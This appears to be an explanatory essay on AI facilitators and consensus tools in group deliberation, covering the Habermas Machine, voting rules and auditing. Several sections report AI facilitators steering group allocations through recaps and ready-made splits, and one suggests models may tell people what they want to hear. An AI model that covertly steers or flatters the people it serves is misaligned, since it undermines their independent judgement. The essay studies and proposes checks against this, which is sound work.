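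The researchers had planned to analyse agreement and preferences. They looked for steering afterwards and call that analysis exploratory. With nine charities and two facilitators, there were 18 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about one would look significant by chance. The number of comparisons alone probably doesn't explain the finding, because a p-value below 0.001 would survive even a strict correction, which would lower the threshold to about 0.003 (0.05 / 18).

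Both reductions are measured against the same unfacilitated discussions, so neither independently confirms the other. If each charity came up once per group, only about 75 groups discussed the women's fund without a facilitator. If those groups happened to include unusually keen supporters of the fund, both facilitators would appear to have reduced its share. Comparing each group's final allocation with what its members wanted before the discussion would help to rule this out. The statistical test also assumes that observations are independent. If it counted people rather than groups, it made the evidence look stronger than it is, because the three people in each group had just agreed on a split.

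A second example of steering is weaker because it compares groups from two studies with different participants. Groups facilitated by Gemini in the first study gave more to the International Fund for Animal Welfare (IFAW) than unfacilitated groups in the second study. The first study had no unfacilitated groups.

The finding about the women's fund is a good reason to test AI facilitators for steering, but it is too uncertain to use as an estimate of how much they steer. The fund's final payout of $838, slightly more than an equal one-ninth share, doesn't isolate the effect either, because it combines facilitated and unfacilitated rounds. In the community centre committee, a much smaller push could still matter, because Margaret and Dev want to build, Colin doesn't, and the vote depends on Ruth and Tomasz.

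### From recap to anchor

A facilitator may change a group's allocation even if its instructions forbid it to suggest one. After reading the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues proposed that recaps give unusual suggestions more weight than they would otherwise have.

Suppose the committee is discussing how much to spend, and Colin names a figure far below everyone else's. Without a facilitator, the others might ignore it, and his message would soon scroll out of view. An AI facilitator that recaps the discussion would list Colin's figure beside the others, in the same format. The members would then have seen it twice, the second time from a party they take to be neutral. People tend to believe a claim more when they have seen it before. They also tend to stay too close to a number they have recently seen, which psychologists call anchoring. People who need to agree quickly also look for an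 option that stands out, as a figure in a recap does. The next proposals may therefore move towards Colin's figure, and the next recap would repeat them.

One discussion with Gemini followed much of this pattern. Three participants were dividing money between two animal charities and a charity that houses orphans. Bear had started with 40/40/20. Alligator had chosen 50/50/0 but offered to change it. Gemini restated both splits, and Bear then offered to move to 50/50/0. Gemini proposed that split to the group and kept asking until all three had accepted it. It announced the decision less than three minutes after its first message. Gemini did also ask whether anyone wanted to make a case for the orphans. All three had favoured animals from the start and might have ended up with the same split on their own.

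GPT-5 mini went further in another discussion by offering three ready-made splits as starting points before anyone had mentioned a number. Two of the three members went on to pick one. GPT-5 mini then chose, on its own, to average the members' proposals. One member, Llama, had accepted 20% for the rainforest charity but now asked for 50%, and the average for that charity rose from 13% to 23%. When a facilitator averages proposals, any member can pull the result their way by exaggerating. The group ran out of time without agreeing.

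The anchoring explanation is plausible, but the results don't fit it very well. The questioning facilitator had a larger effect on the women's fund than the summarising one, even though recaps were the summarising facilitator's main job. Repeating unusual proposals would also push allocations up in some groups and down in others. For the average to fall, the facilitators must have repeated low proposals for the women's fund more often than high ones, or the low ones must have influenced groups more. Parisi and colleagues note that the largest shifts occurred for charities on which unfacilitated participants varied most, which would have given the AI more unusual proposals to repeat. But averages also differ more by chance when individual answers vary more. A better test would randomly assign groups to recaps with or without the members' figures.

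In the meantime, designers could take the easy precaution of having the committee's AI facilitator recap members' reasons without their figures. The playbook in *Learning to GUIDE the Group* similarly favours questions over numerical templates, because templates could anchor the group's decision.

### Feeling included and being included

Participants praised the AI facilitators for including everyone. When those in the second study explained why they preferred a condition, 90 comments about the summarising facilitator and 106 about the questioning one mentioned inclusion. Across the two facilitators combined, inclusion was the most common reason for preferring an AI facilitator, although more people praised the summarising one for its recaps (141) and the questioning one for its questions (134).

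In the transcripts, messages were no more evenly distributed among members of facilitated groups, who together sent about one fewer message per round. Participants' ratings immediately after each round showed no improvement either (table above). Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion".

That may be too harsh, because counting messages is a crude way to measure inclusion. Suppose the AI facilitator asks Tomasz about the library, he replies once, and the others spend the next day discussing his idea. He has sent few messages but had a lot of influence. The researchers recommend that future studies measure influence and whether members take up one another's ideas. Their results show that facilitation did not spread messages more evenly among members, but this doesn't settle whether people were wrong to feel included.

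Conversely, information sharing can improve without members feeling that they contributed more. In the city task in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, groups with an AI facilitator were more likely to hear new facts from every member than groups with a human facilitator or none. Yet members of the AI-facilitated groups did not rate their own contribution or influence any higher. Measures of what members share therefore can't replace members' own ratings, or vice versa.

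Participants in the second charity study significantly preferred having an AI facilitator to having none. Those who said they cared how the money was divided were less likely to prefer having none (a correlation of −0.32). People who preferred no facilitator usually said their group already agreed.

In the first study, participants preferred Gemini and GPT-5 mini to Haiku. Gemini wrote 82% of all the words in its discussions and GPT-5 mini wrote 85%, compared with 65% for Haiku. Participants in Haiku's groups also sent slightly more messages. A developer who chose a model by user ratings would have rejected Haiku, even though it left participants the largest share of the discussion.

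A more worrying claim in the abstract is that participants "reported greater trust in the process" in the conditions where the AI steered outcomes. However, none of the survey questions in the paper's appendix is about trust. After each round, participants rated their satisfaction, whether they had felt heard, how well the group had worked together and how strongly they felt about their allocation. If an AI was present, they also rated how comfortable they were with it and whether it had made the discussion more productive. Average ratings for satisfaction, feeling heard and working together were almost identical with and without an AI. The claim therefore seems to rest on participants' preference for facilitation and their written praise. To support it, the researchers would need to ask about trust directly and compare the answers across conditions.

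### When influence is legitimate

An AI facilitator can affect a decision without doing anything wrong. Suppose it finds the published heating costs of a similar building and posts them with the source, and Ruth decides that the town can't afford the centre. The facilitator has changed her vote, but she can check the figure and Dev can dispute it. If she instead votes no because the facilitator repeated Colin's tax estimate in four recaps, she has learned nothing new, and she would probably be annoyed to find out what had influenced her. Harder cases fall in between, such as when the facilitator posts only true facts but mostly those that favour one side, or asks only the centre's supporters to justify themselves.

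The shift away from the women's fund could be of either kind. Both facilitators had instructions not to introduce their own ideas, so they weren't supposed to supply information. But a facilitator that asks for reasons may bring out doubts that members would otherwise keep to themselves. In one unfacilitated group, a participant said the women's charity was "too vague" and wanted to know how it would spend the money. If the AI's questions brought out more objections like this, members may have moved their money for reasons they could defend. This would also explain why the questioning facilitator had the larger effect. Researchers could check this by counting the arguments for and against the fund in each condition.

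Deliberative Polls offer one possible standard for legitimate influence, because participants hear balanced information and talk to people who disagree with them. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested whether LLMs change people's minds in the same direction as these polls do. In the study, 4,088 Americans each chatted with one of six models. Three-quarters discussed policies from one of 12 topics, and the rest chatted about travel. The study then compared changes in opinion on 65 proposals with those in four earlier Deliberative Polls.

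LLM conversations about policy tended to move average opinion in the same direction as the polls had, while conversations about travel did not. But the polls had also narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans across the political questions by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, while in the LLM conversations it grew by a negligible 0.03. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, though the study didn't test this.

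It is reassuring when an LLM shifts people's opinions in the same direction as a Deliberative Poll, but this doesn't prove that its influence is legitimate. An LLM could move people in the same direction by worse means, or in the opposite direction with better information. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and advise against training models to match the polls. Their participants also talked to an LLM alone, with no one else present to object.

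Human facilitators also influence what groups decide. *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Spada and Vreeland, 2013) describes an experiment in which 107 students decided some of the requirements for their politics course. They discussed the options in groups of about five and then held a binding vote. Some moderators stayed neutral, while others, chosen at random, argued for one option. With neutral moderators, 17% of students voted to replace two of three short papers with a final paper. When the moderator argued for that option, support was about 20 percentage points higher. Spada and Vreeland also cite a national consultation in São Tomé and Príncipe in which differences between moderators accounted for more than a third of the variation in outcomes.

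The moderators in the course experiment openly took sides, so the 20-point effect isn't comparable with the 5.5-point shift among the charity groups. Neither charity study included a human facilitator, so they can't show whether an AI steers groups more than a person would. Even if it doesn't, one AI system used in every group could push them all the same way, whereas if a council hires ten moderators with different biases, some of those biases may cancel out. Switching to another model might not help much, because Hewitt and colleagues found no reliable differences in how their six models changed people's opinions.

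### Political slant and persuasion

Recent evidence on political slant mostly concerns summaries, which AI facilitators write often. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) examined LLM summaries of European Parliament debates. Whether a summary included a speaker depended partly on when they spoke, what language they used and which party they belonged to. Summarising the debate in stages reduced the effect of speaking order, which made differences between parties easier to see. Claude models in particular covered left-of-centre speakers more completely than other speakers. Similar biases might cause a summary of the committee's chat to leave out Colin's objections or the point Tomasz made in the middle of a long thread.

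An AI can also remove slant unevenly. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that browser summaries were less partisan than the articles they were based on. But the summaries toned down articles favourable to Republicans much more than other articles, especially in Microsoft's Edge. A facilitator that did this would make each message sound more moderate but weaken one side more than the other. This could be hard to notice, because each summary might look unbiased on its own.

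Choosing what to follow up can have a similar effect. *Designing AI-Supported Focus Groups* (2026) argues that AI tools can seem unobtrusive while influencing which themes a group explores in depth, but it makes a design argument and doesn't measure this influence. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) warns that models can show political bias even when their prompts ask for neutrality, but it studied AI agents debating each other. Neither paper measures how a live facilitator changes people's votes.

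*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) is the persuasion study closest to a group discussion. One AI agent tried to persuade a human participant while another acted as a fellow listener. When the second agent accepted the argument during the conversation, participants found the argument more persuasive and changed their attitudes more than when the agent remained unpersuaded. The researchers attribute this to conformity, the tendency to go along with others in the same position.

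An AI facilitator doesn't pretend to be a member with an opinion, so the result doesn't apply directly. But it can tell members what the others think. If it posted that most of the committee now supported the centre, Ruth might feel similar pressure, especially if the message was premature. Five people can easily check such a claim by asking one another, but in a consultation with hundreds of participants, most would have to trust the AI.

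### How to check for steering

An organiser can check for steering by leaving some randomly chosen groups without a facilitator. If the AI-facilitated groups then support the centre more or less often than the others, the difference is due to facilitation or chance. Comparing people's views before and after isn't enough, because discussion alone often changes minds. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, participants moved slightly towards the policies they discussed, by 0.15 on a five-point scale. The shift was the same with the hand-written prompts and the learned playbook. But every group had a facilitator, so nobody can tell whether the AI or the conversation caused the shift.

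This method takes many groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, an organiser would need about 63 groups with an AI facilitator and 63 without. Smaller differences would require far more groups. The council has one committee, which will decide once, so it would have to rely on tests by the developer or by other towns. Those tests should compare groups rather than individuals, and the testers should say in advance which outcomes they will examine. Adding groups with human facilitators would show whether any steering comes from the AI or from facilitation in general.

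Replaying discussions takes less work. The auditor stops a real transcript at the point where the AI spoke and has other models, or the same model with different prompts, write the next message. If one model mentions the tax bill in 80% of its recaps and another in 40%, the difference is worth investigating. Given the bias in the parliamentary summaries, an auditor can also change the transcript, for example by moving Colin's message from the middle of the discussion to the end, and see whether the recap treats it differently.

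A replay can show what an AI facilitator would have written, but not how people would have responded. *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, which used replays to compare playbooks, cautions that no one can yet simulate an intervention's effects on a group faithfully enough. It is therefore best to use replays to find suspicious differences and live groups to test whether those differences change any decisions. It also helps if the system records why it spoke. For example, the playbook facilitator cites the rules it applies, so an auditor could check whether it applied a rule about quick agreement only when the group was leaning toward one particular option.

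Parisi and colleagues recommend measuring outcomes, the discussion itself and participants' perceptions separately, because a good result on one can hide a problem with another. For outcomes, they distinguish how far a group agrees from what it agrees on. A council running many groups would record how often each option won and how many votes were unanimous. To study the discussion, it could record who spoke, whose points appeared in recaps and which suggestions others took up. It should also look at the spread of participants' ratings within each group, since the average can be good when four members are content and the fifth feels shut out.

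## How opinions become a group statement

Steering can also happen after the discussion, when someone turns five people's views into one text. The community centre committee has to publish a group statement, a short text that expresses its judgement. If Margaret writes it, Colin may suspect her of playing down the taxes. An LLM can write dozens of drafts in the time she needs for one, but somebody has to choose between them. The method of choosing can matter as much as the writing.

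The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, the mediator mentioned in the first section. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). Several of the same researchers wrote the 2026 paper on AI mediation that earlier sections drew on. The system is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that political decisions should rest on public argument between free and equal citizens.

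### The Habermas Machine step by step

The machine mediates between participants, who each write to it privately and never talk to one another. A round on one question takes about 15 minutes.

1. Each participant has five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. An LLM reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements. A second model predicts how each participant would rank them, and a voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings. The machine repeats this step to give participants several statements to compare.
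3. Participants rate and rank these statements, and the same voting rule picks a winner from their real rankings.
4. Each participant privately writes a critique of the winner.
5. The LLM writes new candidates, using the opinions, the first winner and the critiques. After another round of predicted voting, participants rank the revised statements.
6. Each participant says whether they prefer the first winner or the revised one.

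Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that participants see four statements at a time, each selected from its own set of 16 candidates. The LLM therefore writes 64 candidates, and predicted votes eliminate 60 before anyone reads them.

Both models are versions of Chinchilla, an LLM that DeepMind built in 2022. The researchers trained the predictor on rankings from earlier participants, using a standard formula called the Bradley-Terry model. The predictor reads one person's opinion and gives each candidate a score r. The probability that this person prefers candidate a to candidate b is then

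P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues report that the predicted election contributed most to participants' support for the statements, and that the small, specially trained predictor did better than a much larger general-purpose LLM of the time.

The predictor can still be wrong about how people would rank the statements. LLMs may be less accurate about people who don't naturally write in standard English, and Tomasz has written so little that any model's prediction would be a guess. He could rank the final four statements himself, but he couldn't bring back one that the predictor had wrongly eliminated on his behalf. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants their predicted rankings and letting them correct mistakes.

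The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares candidates in pairs, and a candidate that beats each of the others by a majority wins. Sometimes none does, as when the committee in the first section considered refurbishing the library. The method then looks at chains of victories and rates each chain by its narrowest victory. Refurbishing beats doing nothing by four votes to one. The only chain in the other direction is weaker, because doing nothing beats building, and building beats refurbishing, by just three to two each. The method therefore rules out doing nothing. Building and refurbishing tie, so the committee would need a tie-break.

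The researchers chose this method because it keeps similar drafts from splitting the vote. If the LLM wrote six near-identical drafts in favour of the centre and one against, the one against couldn't win just because the other six had divided their supporters' votes.

### What the experiments found

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one person in each to mediate. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement, but they were not professionals. The other members compared one statement by the mediator with one by the machine, without a critique stage, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. This is a percentage of choices, and each person made several. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) instead gives it as a percentage of participants.

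The machine's lead over amateurs was modest. Its statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the amateurs' 105, and participants tended to prefer longer statements. Participants still agreed more with the machine's statements after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly they summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

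The critiques seem to have helped. In the three main sets of experiments, with 1,692 people in 349 groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have preferred it because they had worked on it for longer, so the researchers ran 50 more groups. After writing critiques, these participants ranked statements that a machine had generated either with or without those critiques, and they preferred the ones generated with them.

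The researchers also measured agreement within each group as the gap between the percentage of members on one side of an issue and the percentage on the other. A group split three to two scores 20, and one split four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points after deliberation, the same rise as if one in every five groups had gone from a three-to-two split to a four-to-one split. In the first set of experiments, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

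In another 75 groups, people read and rated each other's opinions without any mediation, and the groups stayed as divided as before. The paper's summary describes this as people directly exchanging views, but they could not reply to one another. The comparison therefore shows that the machine brought people closer together than reading did, but not how it compares with conversation, which greatly increased agreement in the charity experiments without any AI. An exploratory analysis also found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the effect may come from private mediation in general.

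Finally, 200 people chosen to be representative of the UK population took part in a virtual citizens' assembly of three one-hour sessions in 2023. The results were similar. On five of nine questions, there was some evidence that opinion shifted in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the prison population, for example, rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change. The researchers concluded that bias in the AI had not caused the shifts, because groups that saw more statements leaning one way were not significantly more likely to move that way. But their estimate of this effect (0.11, standard error 0.07) is also compatible with some influence.

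Independent testing has been slow. Palomo Hernández (2025) observed in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that only the machine's designers had tested it. Chooi and colleagues have since examined its voting rule, but with simulated voters. Tessler and colleagues cite early evidence that a similar tool can improve Community Notes, the corrections that users of the social network X attach to posts.

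### The weight of the minority

To find out whether the machine ignored minorities, the researchers used a model that turns texts into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each question they drew a line between "yes, I agree" and "no, I disagree" and worked out where every opinion and group statement fell on it. They then treated the position of each statement as a weighted average:

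statement = w × minority opinions + (1 − w) × majority opinions

Suppose opinions on the community centre run from 0, firmly against, to 1, firmly for. The minority's opinions average 0.2 and the majority's average 0.8. With a minority weight w of 0.29, the statement's position is about 0.63. Raising the weight to 0.36 moves it to about 0.58, slightly closer to the minority.

In the experiments, minorities made up 29% of participants in divided groups, and the first statements gave their opinions a proportional weight of 0.29 on average. After the critiques, the average weight rose to 0.36. Tessler and colleagues think the first statement tended to appeal to the majority, which led the minority to object and the machine to revise the statement in the minority's favor.

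People's own opinions moved more often toward the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of divided rounds, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. A statement can give extra space to the minority's arguments and still help persuade some members of the minority to change sides.

Chooi and colleagues point out that the weights are averages over many groups, so they don't guarantee anything to the minority in a particular group. The Schulze method can also override a minority to satisfy a slim majority.

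### The same rankings, different winners

Suppose the committee has three drafts. Draft A calls for building the centre now, Draft B for building it once grants cover the running costs, and Draft C for putting off the decision for a year. Margaret, Dev and Tomasz rank them A, B, C, while Colin and Ruth rank them B, C, A.

In pairwise votes, A beats both B and C by three to two, so the Schulze method picks A. Two of the five members would then have to put their names to the draft they like least.

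The Borda count, another common voting rule, gives a draft two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for a third place:

| Draft | From Margaret, Dev and Tomasz | From Colin and Ruth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: build now | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 6 |
| B: build once grants cover running costs | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 7 |
| C: decide next year | 3 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 |

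Draft B wins, and no member ranks it last. The members' opinions and the drafts are the same in both cases, so whether the published statement accommodates Colin and Ruth depends only on the rule.

That doesn't make Borda the correct rule. Margaret could fairly complain that A lost even though a majority ranked it first. Borda also lacks the protection against similar drafts that led the designers to choose the Schulze method. But choosing either rule is a political choice, and the council should make it openly before it sees the drafts. Otherwise it could try several rules and publish the result it likes.

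The critique stage might soften the outcome under the Schulze method. If A won the first vote, Colin and Ruth would object to the running costs. The LLM might then write a revised draft much like B, but Colin and Ruth's three colleagues could still vote it down.

### A veto in proportion to size

Chooi and colleagues propose a stricter test of common ground, the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. It gives every group of voters the power to block some drafts, and larger groups can block more. A group of t voters out of n blocks a draft if all of them prefer the same set of other drafts to it, and

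share of all drafts in that set > 1 − t/n

Colin and Ruth are two of the five voters, so to block a draft, they must both prefer more than three-fifths of the drafts to it. They both prefer B and C to A, and two of the three drafts are enough, so they block A. All five members prefer B to C, which blocks C. Margaret, Dev and Tomasz prefer A to B, but a group of three needs more than two-fifths of the drafts and A is only a third, so they can't block B, the only draft left.

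With more drafts, even one person gets a veto. If there were 16, Colin alone could block his three least favourite. In a procedure called vote by veto, the five members could take turns striking out three drafts each. The one remaining draft would always pass the test.

An LLM can write endless drafts, so Chooi and colleagues measure a set of drafts by how likely the LLM is to produce one of them. They also add a small tolerance, ε, to the right-hand side of the formula, because nobody can inspect every possible draft. The smallest ε at which a draft survives shows how far the draft falls short of common ground. In the committee's example, this value is 0 for B, about 0.07 for A and 0.33 for C. Halving ε requires sampling roughly four times as many drafts, and Chooi and colleagues prove that no method can do fundamentally better.

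Researchers tested several rules for choosing a group statement, using statements and voter preferences that ChatGPT had generated for a range of invented people. The Schulze method and a simple count of first choices both sometimes chose statements that fell well short of common ground. LLMs that wrote a common-ground statement directly did well, but much less so when the researchers hadn't tuned them to the population. Since an LLM invented the voters, these results are better evidence about the rules than about how real people would respond.

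The veto also depends on which drafts the LLM tends to write. If 90% of the drafts supported building the centre, Colin and Ruth could block the versions they disliked most, but they would have trouble blocking the centre itself. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that voters must find the mix of drafts broadly acceptable. The original Habermas Machine has a related weakness, because its designers prevented exact duplicates but did nothing else to make the drafts representative.

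### Several statements or a map

A group can settle on several statements instead of one. Fish and colleagues developed generative social choice, a framework that produces a slate of statements. *Habermolt* (2026) describes it as guaranteeing that the slate represents people's opinions proportionally.

Suppose the council asks 100 residents for their views and wants five statements, each representing 20 people. An LLM searches for the statement that some group of 20 would support most strongly. The system sets those 20 people aside and repeats the search with the other 80, and so on until everyone belongs to a group. The guarantee is essentially that if 20 residents share a view they strongly support, at least one of them will end up with a statement they like nearly as much or more.

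The committee could publish a slate of two, with A for Margaret, Dev and Tomasz and B for Colin and Ruth. This would represent everyone well, but the council would still have to decide what to build. The guarantee also depends on the LLM being able to find the best-supported statement at each step. Chooi and colleagues consider this much harder than sampling drafts, which is all an LLM has to do in their own method.

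In Polis, the tool that Taiwan's vTaiwan initiative uses, participants submit short statements and vote on each other's. The software then groups people who voted in similar ways and shows organisers where the groups agree and differ. To find common ground, it looks for statements with high approval in every group, an approach called bridging.

Bridging can change which statement ranks first. Suppose residents form a group of 80 and a group of 20. If 90% of the large group and 20% of the small one approve of building now, overall approval is 76%. If 65% of the large group and 60% of the small one approve of building with grants, overall approval is only 64%, but support in the small group is three times as high. A simple count would rank building now first, while bridging would favour building with grants.

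The protection covers only the groups that the software finds. Parents of disabled children might be spread across both groups and dislike a statement that both groups approve of overall. The proportional veto core would let them block it if there were enough of them and they agreed on enough alternatives. Tessler and colleagues (2026) add that voting on separate statements may miss the reasons behind people's views. If Colin and Ruth both reject a statement about taxes, the map won't show that he objects to the amount and she to the lack of a budget.

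### Scaling up

In the 2024 experiments, at most five people contributed opinions to a statement. An LLM could read a thousand opinions at once, but Tessler and colleagues warn that trying to please everyone might then produce short, bland statements. It would also be hard to check whether a statement reflected what people had written or included opinions the LLM had made up.

One proposal is to combine opinions in stages. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the AI would write a statement for each table. It would then combine these statements in groups of ten, and finally combine the ten results into one. People could inspect the statements at every stage, which is easier than checking a single summary of a thousand opinions.

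However, working in stages could erase a minority view. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 residents opposed the centre and were spread evenly, two at each table. Under a majoritarian rule, they could lose the vote at all 100 tables, and the next stage would begin with 100 statements in favour and no sign of opposition. Sending the next stage a slate from each table, or at least a note of its dissent, would reduce this risk.

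*Habermolt* points to another limit. Even if drafting is faster, participants still have to find time to read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

### Reasons to misreport

All of these methods assume that people say what they think, but people can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their views. Under the Borda count, B beat A by seven points to six. If Margaret and Dev guessed this would happen, they could put B last, even though they prefer it to C. B would then fall to five points and A would win with six. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that every voting rule that picks a single winner from three or more possible winners is open to such tactics, unless one voter decides everything.

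A system that reads opinions gives people other ways to exaggerate. Colin could claim that he wouldn't accept a centre on any terms, to try to pull the drafts towards his view. An earlier version of the Habermas Machine, from 2022, added up predicted levels of agreement, so someone with very strong predicted feelings could count for more. The 2024 version uses rankings, which limit this effect because Colin can't rank a draft lower than last. But his exaggerated opinion could still change what the LLM writes and the predictor's estimate of how he would vote. He could also exaggerate in his critique, and the revised statements tend to give minorities extra weight.

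Private submissions may make this harder to detect. In the committee's chat, Ruth could remind Colin that he was open to a grant-funded centre last week. If he writes only to the machine, nobody else sees the change.

Tessler and colleagues say they can't easily predict how strategic behaviour would affect such a complex system. They note that people might learn to manipulate it through repeated use, even without understanding exactly how it works. They recommend having testers try to manipulate it before anyone relies on it, looking for ways to detect insincere contributions, and designing rules that reward honesty. They also ask whether people would take part in good faith if real political decisions were at stake. The 2024 experiments couldn't test this, because no political decisions depended on the results.

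### Is agreement the right goal?

Several philosophers and political scientists object to the aim of the Habermas Machine rather than to its accuracy. Palomo Hernández argues that the machine treats agreement as something deliberation must produce. On his reading of Habermas, people in a discussion should be open to agreeing, because otherwise they are only trying to get their way. They don't have to agree, and any agreement they reach should remain open to challenge. A discussion may have gone well if it ends with two sides understanding why they can't agree.

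He also objects that participants never argue with each other. They write twice and evaluate drafts twice, always alone, and if they change their minds, they do so in response to text that an algorithm selects for its likely appeal. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, call this "deliberation without citizens". They think it distracts from the work of parties, unions and social movements, through which people can exert power together. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, is more open to using AI in deliberation, but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and how morally inclusive it is.

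Some of Palomo Hernández's criticism doesn't apply to the 2024 system. He calls its idea of fairness utilitarian, meaning that it maximises the group's total satisfaction, but that describes the 2022 version. The 2024 system uses the Schulze method, which doesn't add up satisfaction, as its choice of A over B shows. He also criticises the designers for letting an LLM generate the discussion questions, though he grants that participants could choose their own.

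The criticism that the procedure forces agreement is partly right. It always produces a winner, even if everyone dislikes all the drafts, because rankings show only which drafts people prefer. But participants also rate how much they agree with each statement, so an organiser could refuse to publish one with low ratings. The organiser could also hold a vote in which members adopt or reject the winning text.

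Tessler and colleagues (2026) offer a defence, though they don't reply to these critics by name. They take their idea of common ground from linguistics, where the term covers whatever people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they believe it. On this account, common ground can be a set of shared values or a statement of where the group agrees and disagrees. Such a statement gives the group an agenda for its next discussion. People may also accept an outcome they dislike because they consider the process fair. The AI's statements are proposals that people can criticise or reject, and Tessler and colleagues say the AI should not force opinions into a single view.

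Participants may be more honest if they are kept apart, because nobody can judge them for their opinions. But they also have less chance to build trust and empathy, which a committee that has to keep working together may need more than a well-written statement.

This defence answers the claim that a consensus statement must hide disagreement, but it fits less well with how the researchers trained and tested the machine. They asked participants whether they personally agreed with a statement, not whether they accepted it as a fair account of where the group stood. They also counted it as a success when groups became less divided. A machine trained this way will describe a disagreement only if it predicts that people will like the description.

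The drafting instructions could change this. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that an organiser could prompt the Habermas Machine to bring out disagreement instead of consensus. The committee might then publish something like "All five of us think the youth club needs a new room. Three of us would build the centre now, and two would wait until grants cover the running costs." Members might rate that draft lower than one saying that the whole town values its young people, but the council would learn much more from it.

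## Tracing and contesting the group statement

Suppose the AI facilitator gives the committee that draft about the youth club and the grants, with one more sentence at the end: "We also discussed other options." Ruth can't find in it the heating figures she posted in the first week. Tomasz suspects that "other options" means the old library. Colin doesn't know whether the grants were Ruth's idea or the AI's.

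To answer them, the committee needs provenance, a record that links each part of the statement to the contributions it came from. Members also need contestation, a procedure for challenging how the statement represents them, which ends in a correction or a refusal with reasons. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, by Wajdi Zaghouani of Northwestern University in Qatar, sets out a detailed design for both. Zaghouani has not tested the system on real groups, and his one worked example is hypothetical.

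### From a clause back to its sources

The tracing has five stages. First, software splits the statement into clauses of 10 to 25 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). One clause might be "two would wait until grants cover the running costs". Next, a language model compares the clause with each contribution and scores how similar the two are in meaning. Ruth's message about heating bills might score highest, and Colin's message about taxes noticeably lower.

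A high score shows only that two texts are similar, so the third stage tests whether one influenced the other. The system removes Ruth's message and has the LLM rewrite the clause, a test Zaghouani calls knockout regeneration. If the new version no longer mentions running costs, her message probably influenced the original. In the fourth stage, the system looks for explicit citations, such as Dev's message "Ruth is right about the heating". Finally, it reports its confidence in each link, based on whether the similarity score and the knockout test agree. The designers would calibrate this confidence against examples that people had traced by hand.

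Members could then search the record in both directions. Colin could select the clause and ask why it is there, and Ruth could select her message and ask what it influenced. The answer would list the likely sources with a confidence score and its margin of error, such as 0.78 plus or minus 0.09.

Running the knockout test once proves little, because an LLM's wording varies from one attempt to the next. Ruth would have better evidence if running costs appeared in 18 of 20 drafts written with her message and in only 6 of 20 written without it. The test can also miss points that more than one person made. If Margaret and Dev both wrote that the youth club is losing its room, removing either message alone may change nothing, because the LLM still has the other. A system that tested one message at a time would then credit neither of them, so it would also have to try removing similar messages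 together.

The test can't trace how members influenced one another either. If Tomasz's remark about the library prompted Ruth to look up heating costs, removing his remark would leave her figures in place. The record would show only how the LLM used the messages.

Zaghouani expects the computing to be cheap. For 500 participants, he estimates $8 in model fees, 15 minutes of knockout tests and half an hour of review by a facilitator. For 50,000 participants, the fees would rise to only $800, but the tests would take 18 hours and the review more than 24 hours.

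### Measuring what the draft leaves out

Ruth could ask what her message influenced and discover that her heating figures had disappeared. In a consultation with hundreds of people, many would never ask. Zaghouani therefore defines three scores that an organiser could calculate for any draft: coverage, diversity and erasure.

Software first sorts the contributions into clusters with similar content. For each cluster k, it compares every clause in the draft with every contribution in the cluster and keeps the highest similarity, mₖ. A value near 1 means that some clause closely matches something a person in the cluster wrote. Coverage is the weighted average of these best matches, with weights wₖ that add up to 1:

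coverage = Σ wₖ × mₖ

Suppose the council consults 100 residents. Sixty want the centre for the youth club, 30 want to wait for grants, and 10 want full wheelchair access in whatever the town builds. The draft matches the first two clusters well but barely addresses the third.

| Cluster | Best match | Contribution with equal weights | Contribution weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youth club (60 people) | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
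| Wait for grants (30 people) | 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Wheelchair access (10 people) | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Coverage | | 0.67 | 0.81 |

The same draft scores 0.67 if every cluster counts equally and 0.81 if larger clusters count for more. Even if the draft dropped wheelchair access and that match fell to 0, the size-weighted score would still be 0.78. A council that published only that number could hide the omission of a minority, perhaps without noticing. Publishing the best match for every cluster would be safer, whoever sets the weights. Zaghouani also recommends flagging any cluster whose best match is below 0.7, which would catch the ten residents under either weighting. He bases this threshold on typical similarity scores and says pilot studies should adjust it to fit people's own judgements of adequate representation.

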